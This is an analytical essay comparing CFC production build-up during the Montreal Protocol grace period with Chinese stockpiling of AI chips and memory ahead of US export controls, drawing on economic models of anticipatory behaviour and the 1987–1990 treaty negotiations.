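# Building capacity before limits take effect: CFC production in the 1990s and AI chip stockpiling

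## The two cases and the rules behind them

Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer, under the 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. The treaty gave developing countries at least ten more years than industrialised ones, and in that time some of them built large CFC industries, which rich countries later paid to close. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted, in several rounds, the sale to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the memory used with them and the machines that make both. Chinese firms have bought large quantities ahead of new rounds. In both cases, some of those who learned of a limit before it took effect used the interval to build or buy more of what it would restrict.

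The two sets of rules have different foundations. The Montreal Protocol depends on the consent of governments. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection* reports 197 ratifications and describes the protocol as the first treaty to be ratified universally. A government may leave on a year's notice once four years have passed since it took on its obligations. If the parties cannot reach consensus on bringing a deadline forward, a two-thirds vote binds all of them, but it must include a majority of the developing-country parties and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose deadlines on the other.

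The US imposes its export controls unilaterally. China did not agree to them and has no vote on them, and the legal obligation falls on whoever exports the goods, not on China. No treaty fixes a schedule for Chinese buyers or promises them compensation. Lessons from CFCs about timing may therefore apply fairly well to chips, but lessons about bargaining apply less easily.

A grace period is a delay, written into a rule or treaty, before a limit applies to a given party. Lead time is the interval between when people start to expect a limit and when it takes effect, whether or not anyone granted it. Developing countries had a grace period under the Protocol, while Chinese buyers of AI chips have mostly had only lead time.

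### CFCs and how governments count them

CFCs were the working fluid in refrigerators and air conditioners, the gas that expanded insulating foam, and the propellant in spray cans. In 1991 the parties to the Protocol adopted a list of products that contained CFCs or halons, a related group of firefighting chemicals. The list includes car air conditioners, freezers, water coolers, ice machines, aerosols, insulation boards, pipe covers and portable fire extinguishers.

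Some of these substances do more damage than others, so the treaty limits apply to weighted tonnes. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential (ODP), with CFC-11 set at 1. The ODP is also 1 for CFC-12, 0.8 for CFC-113, 0.6 for CFC-115 and 10 for halon-1301. A country multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its ODP and adds up the results within each group. A factory that makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 1,000 tonnes of CFC-115 produces 1,600 ODP tonnes. Producers can therefore shift between the five main CFCs as long as the weighted total stays within the limit.

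Governments report two quantities, and the Protocol limits both. Production is what a country makes, minus what it destroys by approved methods and minus what it uses up as raw material for other chemicals. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 50,000 ODP tonnes, imports 5,000 and exports 20,000 has a consumption of 35,000. (Since 1993 a country may no longer subtract exports to states outside the treaty.)

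Consumption in this sense includes CFCs that go into a warehouse, and each tonne counts in the year somebody makes or imports it. UNEP's *Information Provided by the Parties in Accordance with Article 7* (2002) records an example from Russia, which was due to close its CFC plants by the end of 2000 and stockpiled the chemicals beforehand. The stockpiling showed up in its reported consumption for 2000, which was only 76% below its baseline, the past level from which the treaty calculates a country's allowance. The required cut was 100%, so the treaty secretariat listed the case as a deviation from the schedule.

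### Who received extra time, and how much

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol lets a qualifying developing country delay compliance by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". To qualify, a party's combined yearly consumption of CFCs and halons must be below 0.3 ODP-weighted kilograms per person, either when the Protocol enters into force for it or at any time after that until 1 January 1999. Such a party is called an Article 5 country, and it must stay below the same limit during the delay.

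Because the test measures consumption per head, that ceiling allowed the most tonnage to the most populous countries. It is tight for a small country, but for a country of one billion people it comes to 300,000 ODP tonnes a year, enough for a very large chemical industry.

The secretariat sets out both CFC schedules in UNEP's *Annex A*, and they apply to production and consumption alike:

| | Industrialised countries | Article 5 countries |
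|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at the baseline | 1 July 1989 | 1 July 1999 |
| 50% cut | – | 1 January 2005 |
| 75% cut | 1 January 1994 | – |
| 85% cut | – | 1 January 2007 |
| 100% cut, apart from agreed essential uses | 1 January 1996 | 1 January 2010 |

The freezes are exactly ten years apart, but the end dates are fourteen years apart. Developing countries (Article 5 countries) kept the schedule that the parties had agreed in London in 1990, delayed by ten years. The industrialised countries later brought their own end date forward to 1996 without changing the date for developing countries. India Environment Portal's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* (1999) described the start of the developing countries' freeze as the completion of the grace period.

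The baselines matter as much as the dates. Industrialised countries' allowances were based on 1986, which was already over when governments signed the Protocol in September 1987, so no country could raise its allowance by making more CFCs. Article 5 countries still had time to raise theirs, because their limits after 1999 would depend on how much they produced and consumed from 1995 to 1997. Every later percentage cut would be measured from the same baseline, which the treaty sets at the country's 1995–97 average or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower.

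The drafters dealt explicitly with unfinished factories in industrialised countries. A country could add a new plant's output to its 1986 figure only if the plant was under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987, the day the treaty was signed, and national legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987. The plant also had to be finished by the end of 1990, and its output could not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person. The Article 5 baseline has no comparable date test, so output from a plant that opened in 1994 counted in full, up to the cap.

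Baselines also depend on data that governments report themselves. According to UNEP, as of October 2002, 16 Article 5 countries still had not supplied the data for 1995, 1996 or 1997 that the secretariat needed to calculate their CFC and halon baselines. Seven countries had asked to revise the data behind at least one baseline.

Some factories in industrialised countries could keep making CFCs after the 1996 phase-out to meet the basic domestic needs of Article 5 countries. The annual allowance was set at their average production for this purpose in 1995–97. It fell to 80% of that level in 2003, 50% in 2005 and 15% in 2007, and ended in 2010. Developing countries could therefore import new CFCs throughout their grace period, so those that built plants were not just replacing a lost supply. Industrialised countries also pay the agreed extra costs of compliance in Article 5 countries through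 the Multilateral Fund.

### AI accelerators, memory and the controls on them

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing images. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that GPUs took over this work because the core of an AI model's computation is multiplying matrices and vectors, and a GPU does many such operations at once. The US company Nvidia dominates the market, and its H20 and H200 are among the chips involved in the disputes over sales to China.

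A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack layers of memory vertically and place them close to the processor, which gives the accelerator a much wider path to its data, according to Scientific American. *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026) reports that only three companies make HBM at a globally competitive scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, first restricted HBM as a separate product in December 2024. The Bureau explained in its rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), that accelerators designed in China relied on imported HBM, so limiting the memory would slow Chinese production of the chips.

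A control of this kind first sets a technical threshold. For accelerators the main measure is total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers being processed. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which was the threshold in the first rule, of October 2022. That rule covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. For HBM the threshold is a bandwidth of two gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory stack, and every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded it.

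Goods above the threshold need a licence, and the bureau's review policy affects how likely an exporter is to get one. An exporter should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" but has a chance under case-by-case review. The bureau can therefore loosen or tighten a control without changing the threshold. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of the H200 and comparable chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Applicants must meet several conditions, including that shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers.

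American licensing also covers some foreign-made goods. Companies outside the United States make many of the chips in question, but they use US technology, software or tools. On that basis, the bureau claims jurisdiction over specified foreign-made goods bound for China under the foreign direct product rule. Washington can therefore stop a Korean memory maker from selling to a Chinese customer.

Last, a control has an effective date. The 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. According to its text, US law exempts such rules from the usual requirements of advance notice, public comment and delayed effect, so legally, at least, the US government can impose them without warning.

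### Lead time that nobody granted

Buyers have often had warning of a new limit, sometimes from the rule itself. The December 2024 rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters did not have to comply with the parts on HBM and most of the chipmaking tools until 31 December. This also gave their Chinese customers four more weeks to buy. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to China that month, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, though a single month's total does not show how much of this was a rush to beat the deadline. A wider rule on AI chips followed in January 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security set its main compliance date four months later, on 15 May. The US government dropped that rule before then, so any buyers who hurried had prepared for a limit that never applied.

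Buyers also often know of a rule before it is published. Officials discuss drafts with companies and allied governments, and accounts leak to the press. The law firm Baker McKenzie called the December 2024 controls "long anticipated" when they were released. Legislators give notice more openly. Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026) reports that the chairmen of two House committees publicly urged the administration to restrict sales of advanced equipment. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes a bill to the same end that two senators and a representative introduced on 2 April 2026. Most bills fail, so a bill is weak evidence that a limit will come. But it is good evidence of which goods a limit would cover, and that may be all a buyer who can store those goods needs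 to know.

Thresholds also create lead time. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if both its computing performance and its connection speed met the thresholds. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the same chips as the restricted A100 and H100 with slower connections. Sales of these models to China were legal until a revised rule covered them in October 2023. For about a year, Chinese firms could buy hardware close to what the 2022 rule was meant to keep from them, and they had reason to expect that the rule would be tightened.

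An Article 5 country knew years ahead when its freeze would begin, but a Chinese buyer has to guess whether and when a rule will come and which chips it will cover. Controls can also be loosened as well as tightened. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026), and the bureau changed its rule a month later.

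### Stock and capacity

The most important difference for this comparison is what people accumulate before the limit. A CFC plant is production capacity. It can keep producing year after year, so a production limit has an effect only if the owner runs the plant less or closes it. Stockpiled AI chips can also be used for years, and later export rules don't remove them from their owner, but the chips can't be used to make more chips. Chipmaking tools can provide that capacity. A firm that buys enough of them before a control takes effect, and learns to run them, may be able to produce the restricted chips at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it controls the tools because domestic production is another way to obtain the chips.

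Stockpiled chips also become outdated as newer ones appear. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the computing performance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on 16-bit numbers has doubled about every 1.43 years. At that pace, a top chip stored today would be less than a quarter as fast as the best new one in three years. CFCs do not become obsolete in this way, since a tonne of CFC-12 from 1995 cools a refrigerator as well as a tonne from 2000.

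Both cases mix stockpiles with production capacity. CFCs can be stored, as they were in Russia. A stockpile of HBM supports production, because a Chinese manufacturer with its own processors can keep assembling accelerators until the imported memory runs out. Tools don't provide fully independent capacity, because they need spare parts. US controls cover parts and components as well as whole machines, so the supplying countries keep some hold over equipment they have already sold.

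## Why a known future limit can raise output and buying beforehand

Firms and governments that expect a limit can gain by acting before it arrives, in four ways. They can move output or purchases forward while both are still legal. They can produce more in the years that will determine their later allowance. They can build plant that will be expensive to close. And they can strengthen their bargaining position before a negotiation. A single new factory can serve all four purposes, so we can't tell from a rise in output before a deadline alone what the reason for it was. Most formal models of this behavior come from the economics of climate policy, and some fit factories and chips better than others.

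### Moving output and purchases forward

Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, considered the owner of an oil or coal deposit who has to decide when to sell it. A unit sold today brings in the price minus the extraction cost, and the owner can invest that money at interest. A unit left in the ground earns whatever the price gains in the meantime. The owner has no reason to prefer one over the other when

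interest rate = yearly rise in price ÷ (price − extraction cost)

If fossil fuel owners expect a carbon tax that rises each year, or policies that increasingly shrink demand, waiting to sell becomes less profitable. They sell more today, until today's price has fallen so far that selling now is no more profitable than waiting. Sinn calls this the green paradox, in which a climate policy that tightens gradually can speed up warming.

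In this model, the tax's effect on the timing of sales depends on how fast its rate rises. If extraction costs nothing, a sales tax at a constant rate takes the same share of the price now and later, so it doesn't affect timing, however high it is. A rising rate makes owners sell sooner. Extraction costs weaken this effect, because a tax on the full price makes it less attractive to extract at all. Sinn finds that the tax is neutral if its rate grows each year by the discount rate multiplied by the share of extraction costs in the price. He put that share at about 15% for crude oil in 2006. With a discount rate of 10%, owners would sell sooner only if the tax rate grew by more than 1.5% a year, for example from 20% to more than 20.3%.

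The model assumes a fixed stock that its owners will sell sooner or later. This doesn't fit CFCs, because a company that makes an extra tonne in 1995 does not have a tonne less to sell in 2005. A ban in 2010 therefore gives it no reason to produce more in 1995 unless its customers want to stock up. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, mention a variant by Smulders and others, with no scarce resource, that fits factories better. In that model, people who expect a future policy invest in more physical capital beforehand, and emissions rise because pollution increases with capital.

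The decision is simpler for a buyer. Take a firm that will need an AI chip next year. If it buys now, it pays a year's interest and ends up with an older chip. If it waits, a new rule may block the sale, and the firm then loses the chip's net value, which is what it would have earned with the chip minus the price. Buying early pays if

probability of the limit × net value of the chip > interest + loss from ageing

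A chip might cost $20,000, earn a firm $30,000, and lose $4,000 to interest and ageing if bought a year early. The firm should then buy early if it thinks a ban within the year is more than 40% likely. A chemical that keeps for years loses less in storage, so a lower probability would justify stockpiling it. A good substitute weakens the case for buying early because the firm would lose less under a ban. This assumes that the seller can deliver in time at today's price. If many buyers expect the same limit, the price may rise until there is little to gain from buying early.

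The timing of early buying also depends on whether the date is certain. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, modelled landowners who might lose the right to build at any moment. This risk works like a higher discount rate and makes them build sooner. But if owners knew they would lose the right on a particular day or not at all, none would act before the last day. For goods that take time to make, the last day is the latest date on which a buyer can order and still be supplied before the limit. Orders should therefore bunch shortly before that point if the date is fixed and spread out if it is uncertain, with jumps whenever news makes the limit seem closer.

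### Evidence from land, forests and coal

Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf point out in *Going Full Circle* that much of the literature on the green paradox is stylised theory that does not measure how much the effect matters for policy. Some of the best evidence on early action comes from the US Endangered Species Act, which makes it illegal to damage a protected animal's habitat, even on private land. Landowners can often anticipate the restriction.

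List and colleagues studied more than 60,000 plots of land near Tucson, Arizona, some of which lay inside the designated habitat of a rare owl. Owners inside the habitat developed their land about a year earlier on average than owners of similar plots outside it. Prices of undeveloped land that was likely to fall within the habitat also dropped while the designation was pending, so buyers seem to have taken the threat of restrictions seriously. List and colleagues described the results as preliminary.

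In North Carolina, the Endangered Species Act's restrictions for the red-cockaded woodpecker apply only once the bird lives on a property. It usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, so an owner can legally keep it away by cutting the trees while they are younger. Protecting one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) used 1984–90 data on more than 1,000 forest plots of potential habitat and found that owners were more likely to harvest plots closer to existing colonies, and to harvest the trees there at a younger age. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners near the woodpeckers were especially likely to cut their timber and to clear-cut it.

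The effect did not last. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. Owners may have stopped hurrying because the rules had become milder by then. In 1992, the Fish and Wildlife Service drafted guidelines that halved the area of old pine an owner had to protect for each colony. From 1995, it promised owners no further restrictions if they protected the birds they already had. In the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, where the government decides on logging, Lueck and Michael found that the act reduced harvests instead of bringing them forward.

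Coal provides a more direct test of the green paradox. In November 1990, the US adopted a cap on sulphur dioxide from power plants, known as the Acid Rain Program. It took effect in January 1995 for 263 generating units with high emissions, and in 2000 for most others. Mine owners therefore had four years to sell coal, especially high-sulphur coal, before demand was due to fall. Di Maria and colleagues compared the plants in the first phase with other plants in the same states from 1986 to 1994. They asked whether coal became cheaper after the announcement, and whether the first-phase plants bought more coal or dirtier coal.

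Coal did become cheaper on the spot market, where plants buy it for prompt delivery. After adjusting for quality, transport costs and other factors, Di Maria and colleagues found that spot prices were 9% lower in 1990–92 than in 1987–89. This comparison has no control group, so other causes may have contributed. But the first-phase plants as a whole did not buy significantly more coal than the others. Only those that relied heavily on the spot market did, and their purchases rose by roughly 14–17% relative to other first-phase plants. The first-phase plants also bought cleaner coal on the spot market, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

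The landowners could act alone, and each had a lot to lose by waiting. Most power plants bought coal from mines under contracts that lasted about ten years on average, and they had to meet local demand for electricity whatever coal cost. These contracts and obligations left them little room to respond, so a future limit had little effect on quantities. Chip buyers are like the landowners if suppliers have chips ready to ship, and more like the power plants if other customers have already reserved the output.

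### Raising the baseline

Baselines create an incentive that doesn't depend on storing anything. One extra tonne of CFCs in each year from 1995 to 1997 raised a developing country's baseline by one tonne. The schedule published by UNEP shows what this was worth:

| Period | Share of baseline allowed | Years | Extra allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1999 to 2004 | 100% | 5.5 | 5.5 tonnes |
| 2005–06 | 50% | 2 | 1 tonne |
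| 2007–09 | 15% | 3 | 0.45 tonnes |
| Total | | 10.5 | 6.95 tonnes |

Three extra tonnes thus earned about seven tonnes of later allowance. Most of it came years later, so a producer would have discounted it. At 10% a year, the seven tonnes were worth about 3.8 tonnes in 1996, still more than the three tonnes produced to earn them. A producer that lost a dollar on each extra tonne in 1995–97 would have gained overall if each later tonne of allowance was worth more than about 80 cents.

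This shows that the incentive existed but doesn't prove that any country acted on it. A country whose refrigerator industry was already growing would have gained the same seven tonnes without considering its baseline.

The incentive disappeared once a country reached the baseline cap of 0.3 kilograms per person. Extra allowance also had no value to a country that would have stayed below its limit anyway. Because the treaty gave the allowance to the country, a factory owner could count on a share only if the government was likely to divide it according to past output.

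Exporters also faced uncertainty about the rule. The parties adopted a separate baseline for production at their Ninth Meeting, which the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* dates to 15–17 September 1997, when only three and a half months of the base period remained. The decision, which appears alongside the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, restricted the older baseline to consumption. Because consumption excludes exports, a country that made CFCs for foreign customers could not be sure until then that those tonnes would count.

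The Acid Rain Program avoided this incentive by basing allowances on past years, as the treaty had for industrialised countries. According to Di Maria and colleagues, the program calculated first-phase allowances from fuel use in 1985–87, so plants could not earn a larger allowance by burning more coal in 1991–94. This makes the coal study a cleaner test of whether people shift output to the period before a limit takes effect.

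### Building plant that is costly to close

Money already spent on a factory changes the cost of closing it. Suppose a plant costs $240 per tonne of yearly capacity, lasts eight years and earns $40 a year above its running costs. It earns $320 over its life, so an investor who abandons the project before construction gives up a profit of $80. Once the plant is running, closing it costs the owner $320, because the $240 is gone either way. Anyone who wants to pay the owner not to produce now has to offer four times as much. (These figures ignore interest.)

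This assumes that the plant has no other use and that the owner has a real chance of staying open or receiving compensation. Closure costs the owner less if they can convert the plant to make a legal product or sell the equipment. A government that can close the plant without paying has no reason to care about the owner's $320, although it may care about the workers or the customers who depend on the product.

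In the same example, an expected limit can also deter construction. If production has to end after four years, the plant earns only $160 and the investor loses $80, because the plant needs six years to pay for itself. A limit that is close should therefore discourage new factories, while a more distant one may allow several years of profitable production first. Stockpiling differs because a nearer deadline makes the purchase more urgent. A limit four years away can therefore encourage customers to fill their warehouses while stopping investors from building new plants.

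Compensation can reverse the investor's decision. If the owner expects $100 when the plant closes, that payment and four years of production bring in $260 in total, and a plant that would have lost money becomes worth building. The prospect of payment reduces the risk even if the investor never aimed to collect it. A cut-off date for compensation removes this effect if investors know the date before they build.

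The coal study also contains evidence that people sometimes reduce pollution early to prepare for a limit. After the 1990 law, the sulphur content of the coal that first-phase plants bought on the spot market fell by 0.15 to 0.21 pounds per million British thermal units, relative to other plants in the same states. Di Maria and colleagues found signs that this effect was stronger where state regulators had to approve a plant's compliance plan in advance. Owners in those states already had to show how they would meet the limit, which left them less room to pollute heavily before it took effect.

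### Improving one's position before negotiations

A country can also gain by choosing a technology that makes it expensive to cut emissions, even if a better one costs no more, as Konrad (1992) showed in *Global environmental problems and the strategic choice of technology*. Other countries then expect it to cut little on its own, so they cut more themselves if there is no agreement. If countries do negotiate, it is in a stronger position because the outcome without a deal has shifted in its favour. Buchholz and Konrad (1994) published a later version of the paper under the same title.

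Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, developed this idea for a treaty that everyone expects but nobody has yet signed. Two regions first choose their own policies, such as how much polluting equipment to install. Later they negotiate emissions and a payment between them. Each region then receives

what it would get if talks failed + its bargaining share × the joint gain from a deal

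Suppose regions A and B have equal bargaining power, so they split the gain from any deal equally. If talks fail, A gets 40 and B gets 20. With a deal they get 100 in total, a gain of 40, so A ends up with 60 and B with 40. Now suppose A first builds polluting plants that would harm B if talks failed. Without a deal, B would now get 0, and A would still get 40 after paying for the plants. A deal is now worth 95 in total, because some of the money spent on the plants is lost. The gain from a deal is 55, so A gets 67.5 and B gets 27.5. A is 7.5 better off than if it had not built the plants, but the two regions together are 5 worse off.

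Beccherle and Tirole call this the brinkmanship effect. It is strongest when a region has a lot of bargaining power, and so captures most of the gain from a deal, and when the other region suffers a lot from pollution. A region with little bargaining power has a different reason to delay cleaning up. It will get little more from the talks than it would get without a deal, so it prepares for them to fail. If they did, it would pollute more and get less use out of clean equipment. If each additional unit of pollution does more damage than the last, a third effect is that a region that commits itself to polluting pushes the other to cut back.

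In the model, delaying negotiations always leads to more pollution after the agreement than if the regions had signed one at the start, but not always to more than if they had never negotiated. In one version, where damage rises linearly and old equipment adds to new emissions, the brinkmanship effect and the weak region's motive cancel out, so regions make the same early effort whether or not they expect talks. Each region ignores the harm it does to the other in either case, so a country that pollutes heavily before a treaty may not be trying to gain an advantage in the talks.

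*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) models identical countries that repeatedly invest in renewable energy and then agree on emission limits. Each agreement gives all of them the same energy consumption, so a country that has built more wind and solar power receives a smaller emission allowance. Its partners share the benefit of its investment but not the cost. Countries foresee this and invest less, even less than they would without an agreement. The loss can outweigh the benefit of lower emissions, especially if there are many countries and the technology is expensive and long-lasting.

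Harstad proposes setting limits far enough ahead that countries can invest before the next round of talks, and making them stricter when an agreement is short or about to expire. His result depends on binding emission limits and on governments being unable to write investment into the treaty. Without outside enforcement, a treaty may instead work best if countries invest more than they otherwise should in clean technology, because this makes them less tempted to break it. His evidence that countries act on the bargaining motive is weak. He cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions complained that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

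CFCs fit these models fairly well. They harm every country, and governments negotiated over both limits and payments. For a developing country, putting off the switch to CFC substitutes would be the equivalent of not building wind farms. AI chips fit less well, because the US sets its export controls alone. A stockpile could still help China in talks over trade or AI, but mainly by improving its fallback. In the example above, if A's fallback rises from 40 to 50 and nothing else changes, A gets 65 from the deal instead of 60.

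### Telling the motives apart

Total output or spending before a limit can't distinguish these motives. The timing, the type of purchase and what happens afterwards can help:

| Motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving output or purchases forward | Inventories grow before the limit, and buying drops below its usual level afterwards | Customers use the goods at once, and there is no later drop |
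| Raising the baseline | Output jumps in the base years and falls back in the gap before the freeze | Growth starts earlier and continues through the gap, or the country is above the cap |
| Making closure expensive | Investors build plant that would not pay without compensation, and stop at a cut-off date they knew about | Plants pay for themselves before the limit, or building continues after the cut-off date |
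| Strengthening a bargaining position | Building follows the calendar of negotiations, and officials cite it when they ask for better terms | No talks are in prospect, or the country hides its capacity |

For CFCs, the best period for telling these two motives apart is between the end of 1997 and the freeze in July 1999, when production no longer raised a country's baseline and was not yet limited by the freeze. During those eighteen months, a country that had inflated its output only to get a larger allowance had a reason to cut back, while one that was building up stocks had a reason to keep producing until the freeze began.

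Ordinary growth can produce several of the same patterns, so it helps to compare those facing a limit with others in the same market who don't face it. List and colleagues used owners outside the owl's habitat as a comparison group, and Di Maria and colleagues used power plants outside the first phase. For CFCs, one could compare countries well below the cap with countries already above it. For chips, one could compare Chinese orders for products close to a control threshold with orders for products far below it, before and after news of a new rule.

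## 1987 to 1991: how the prospect of growth won a delay and a fund

The Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987, gave developing countries their ten-year delay. In June 1990 they also gained a fund to pay for their switch away from CFCs. China and India had a large part in winning the fund, although in 1986 China produced only about 11,500 ODP tonnes of CFCs and India about 2,200, compared with roughly a million in industrialised countries. Their bargaining leverage came mainly from the production capacity they could still build.

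### Five years or ten

Two months before the final conference in Montreal, the length of the delay was still open. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), dated 15 July, offered five years and ten years as alternatives. It also gave two options for the consumption limit below which a country would qualify, 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms per person in 1986, and left the later base year blank. The lawyers who prepared the draft noted that the substantive work on the article on the delay was incomplete and asked the conference to take it up early.

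At Montreal, governments agreed on a ten-year delay and chose 1995–97 as the baseline period, which the draft had left blank. They set the threshold at 0.3 kilograms per person a year, higher than either number in the draft. For China, with about 1.1 billion people, this meant a ceiling of 330,000 ODP tonnes of CFCs and halons a year, nearly 29 times its CFC production in 1986.

The first version of the treaty required industrialised countries to cut CFCs by 20% by 1993 and by 50% by 1998, according to Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*. Developing countries were therefore at first delaying a 50% cut rather than a ban.

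Negotiators had discussed exemptions in Geneva that April. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, wanted a freeze and deep cuts that would also bind any major producers or users in the developing world. Egypt's delegate said that an exemption would not by itself increase emissions dramatically. This was plausible for countries that used few CFCs and would probably continue to use few, but much less so for China and India, which do not appear on the attendance list in UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987). Talbot cites 1989 testimony to the US Senate that world CFC production would more than double if China, India, Brazil and Indonesia joined the treaty and used the exemption.

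### The equity case for time and money

At the same session, Argentina's delegate argued that industrialised countries had caused more than 80% of the pollution and used several times as much of the chemicals per person, so nobody could fairly ask developing countries for the same controls. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) likewise reports that developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people in 1987 but used 88% of the CFCs, which works out at more than 20 times as much per person. The most common CFCs also stay in the atmosphere for 75 years or more, so much of what rich countries had released decades earlier was still there when poorer countries wanted to start using them.

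China and India added that they could not afford to replace CFCs while dealing with poverty and disease. Fewer than one in ten Chinese families owned a refrigerator in 1989. CFC-11 had cost $0.50 a pound in 1987, while HFC-134a, a substitute refrigerant, was forecast to cost $3 a pound in 1994. Without help, Chinese and Indian households would have paid more for refrigeration than earlier buyers in rich countries had, because of damage those buyers had mostly caused.

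These arguments support payment more strongly than delay. Families needed refrigerators, and with enough money and technology a country could provide them without CFCs. But the 1987 treaty contained no specific promise of money, so developing countries mainly got extra time. Delay also harms people in poor countries, who depend on the same ozone layer. A spokesman for China's environment agency acknowledged that the Chinese, as a fifth of humanity, would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down. He said China would go on producing the chemicals anyway, because the call for modernisation was "so irresistible".

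### The dispute inside China

At the urging of its scientists, China had sent observers to a UNEP meeting on the ozone layer in May 1986, but its ministries disagreed about joining the treaty. Zhao and Ortolano reconstructed the dispute from interviews with officials in 1997 for *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would take its producers' customers and that some plants would close. Officials were especially alarmed because most of those producers had only just started up. The State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs and that the treaty would slow economic growth.

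The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join. It argued that giving up CFCs would do little economic harm if substitutes were available, and it wanted to keep foreign markets open for Chinese refrigerators.

In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, asked the environment agency to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits of joining the treaty. The ministries agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid, which met both sides' concerns. If aid covered the cost of new technology, the chemical ministry had less to fear from joining, and the refrigerator makers could keep exporting.

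### The trade ban

The light industry ministry's worry came from Article 4 of the treaty, which restricts trade with countries outside it. The United States had told the April 1987 session that it wanted to make staying out unprofitable, and the European Community had proposed banning CFC imports from non-parties. By 1990 the restrictions came in several steps, which UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) sets out:

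- From 1 January 1990, parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties.
- By 1 January 1992, they had to draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Parties that did not object to the list had to ban imports of those products from non-parties within a year of its taking effect.
- From 1 January 1993, they had to ban exports of CFCs to non-parties.
- By 1 January 1994, they had to decide whether it was feasible to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them.

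This was a serious threat to China, which wanted to export refrigerators. The ban on CFC exports mattered too, because China could not meet its own demand. Zhao and Ortolano found that imports still supplied 40% of its CFC consumption in 1991.

But the ban on CFC exports could also have encouraged China to build more CFC plants, because users cut off from foreign CFCs would have had to buy more from domestic producers. Parties had promised to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties, which would have made new plants harder to build, but China already had a number of plants. The trade rules therefore put much more pressure on China's refrigerator exporters than on its chemical producers.

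### Leverage from plants not yet built

By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four, according to Pfluger. Talbot reports that India's use of CFCs was growing by 30% a year, a rate that would multiply it almost fourteenfold in a decade. Both countries had good reasons to expand with or without a treaty, which made the prospect of growth believable without any need for threats.

Zhao and Ortolano write that China had considerable bargaining power because it was the developing world's largest producer and consumer and could expand quickly. For this they cite an interview with one Chinese environment official, about seven years after the talks. The behaviour of those on the other side of the talks is better evidence of that power. Tolba told the parties in London in 1990 that two of the countries still outside the treaty had over a third of the world's people, and that there could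 be no meaningful treaty without incentives for such countries to "leapfrog the CFC phase".

Zhao and Ortolano report no evidence that China built its plants to gain an advantage in the talks. The chemical ministry treated the plants as businesses to protect, and demand for refrigerators was rising anyway. China probably had other reasons to build, but the plants still improved its position, as in the bargaining models of Konrad and of Beccherle and Tirole.

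Joining the Montreal Protocol would not have stopped the growth either, because an Article 5 country could expand up to the ceiling during its delay. Industrialised countries therefore wanted China and India to accept the eventual limits and to build less CFC capacity in the meantime, and money for substitutes could help with both.

### From Helsinki to London

In March 1989, at a London conference on saving the ozone layer, China's environment commissioner said his country would not take part without support. Two months later the parties held their first meeting, in Helsinki, which China and India attended as observers. The Chinese delegates proposed an international fund for protecting the ozone layer and asked developed countries to help others obtain the new technologies. India also lobbied for a fund.

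UNEP's *Report of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1989) shows that the parties responded cautiously. They set up a working group to design methods of financing developing countries' compliance, and these methods would "not exclude the possibility of an international Fund". They also agreed on a list of developing countries and added China to it during the meeting, so China could claim the delay if it joined the Protocol.

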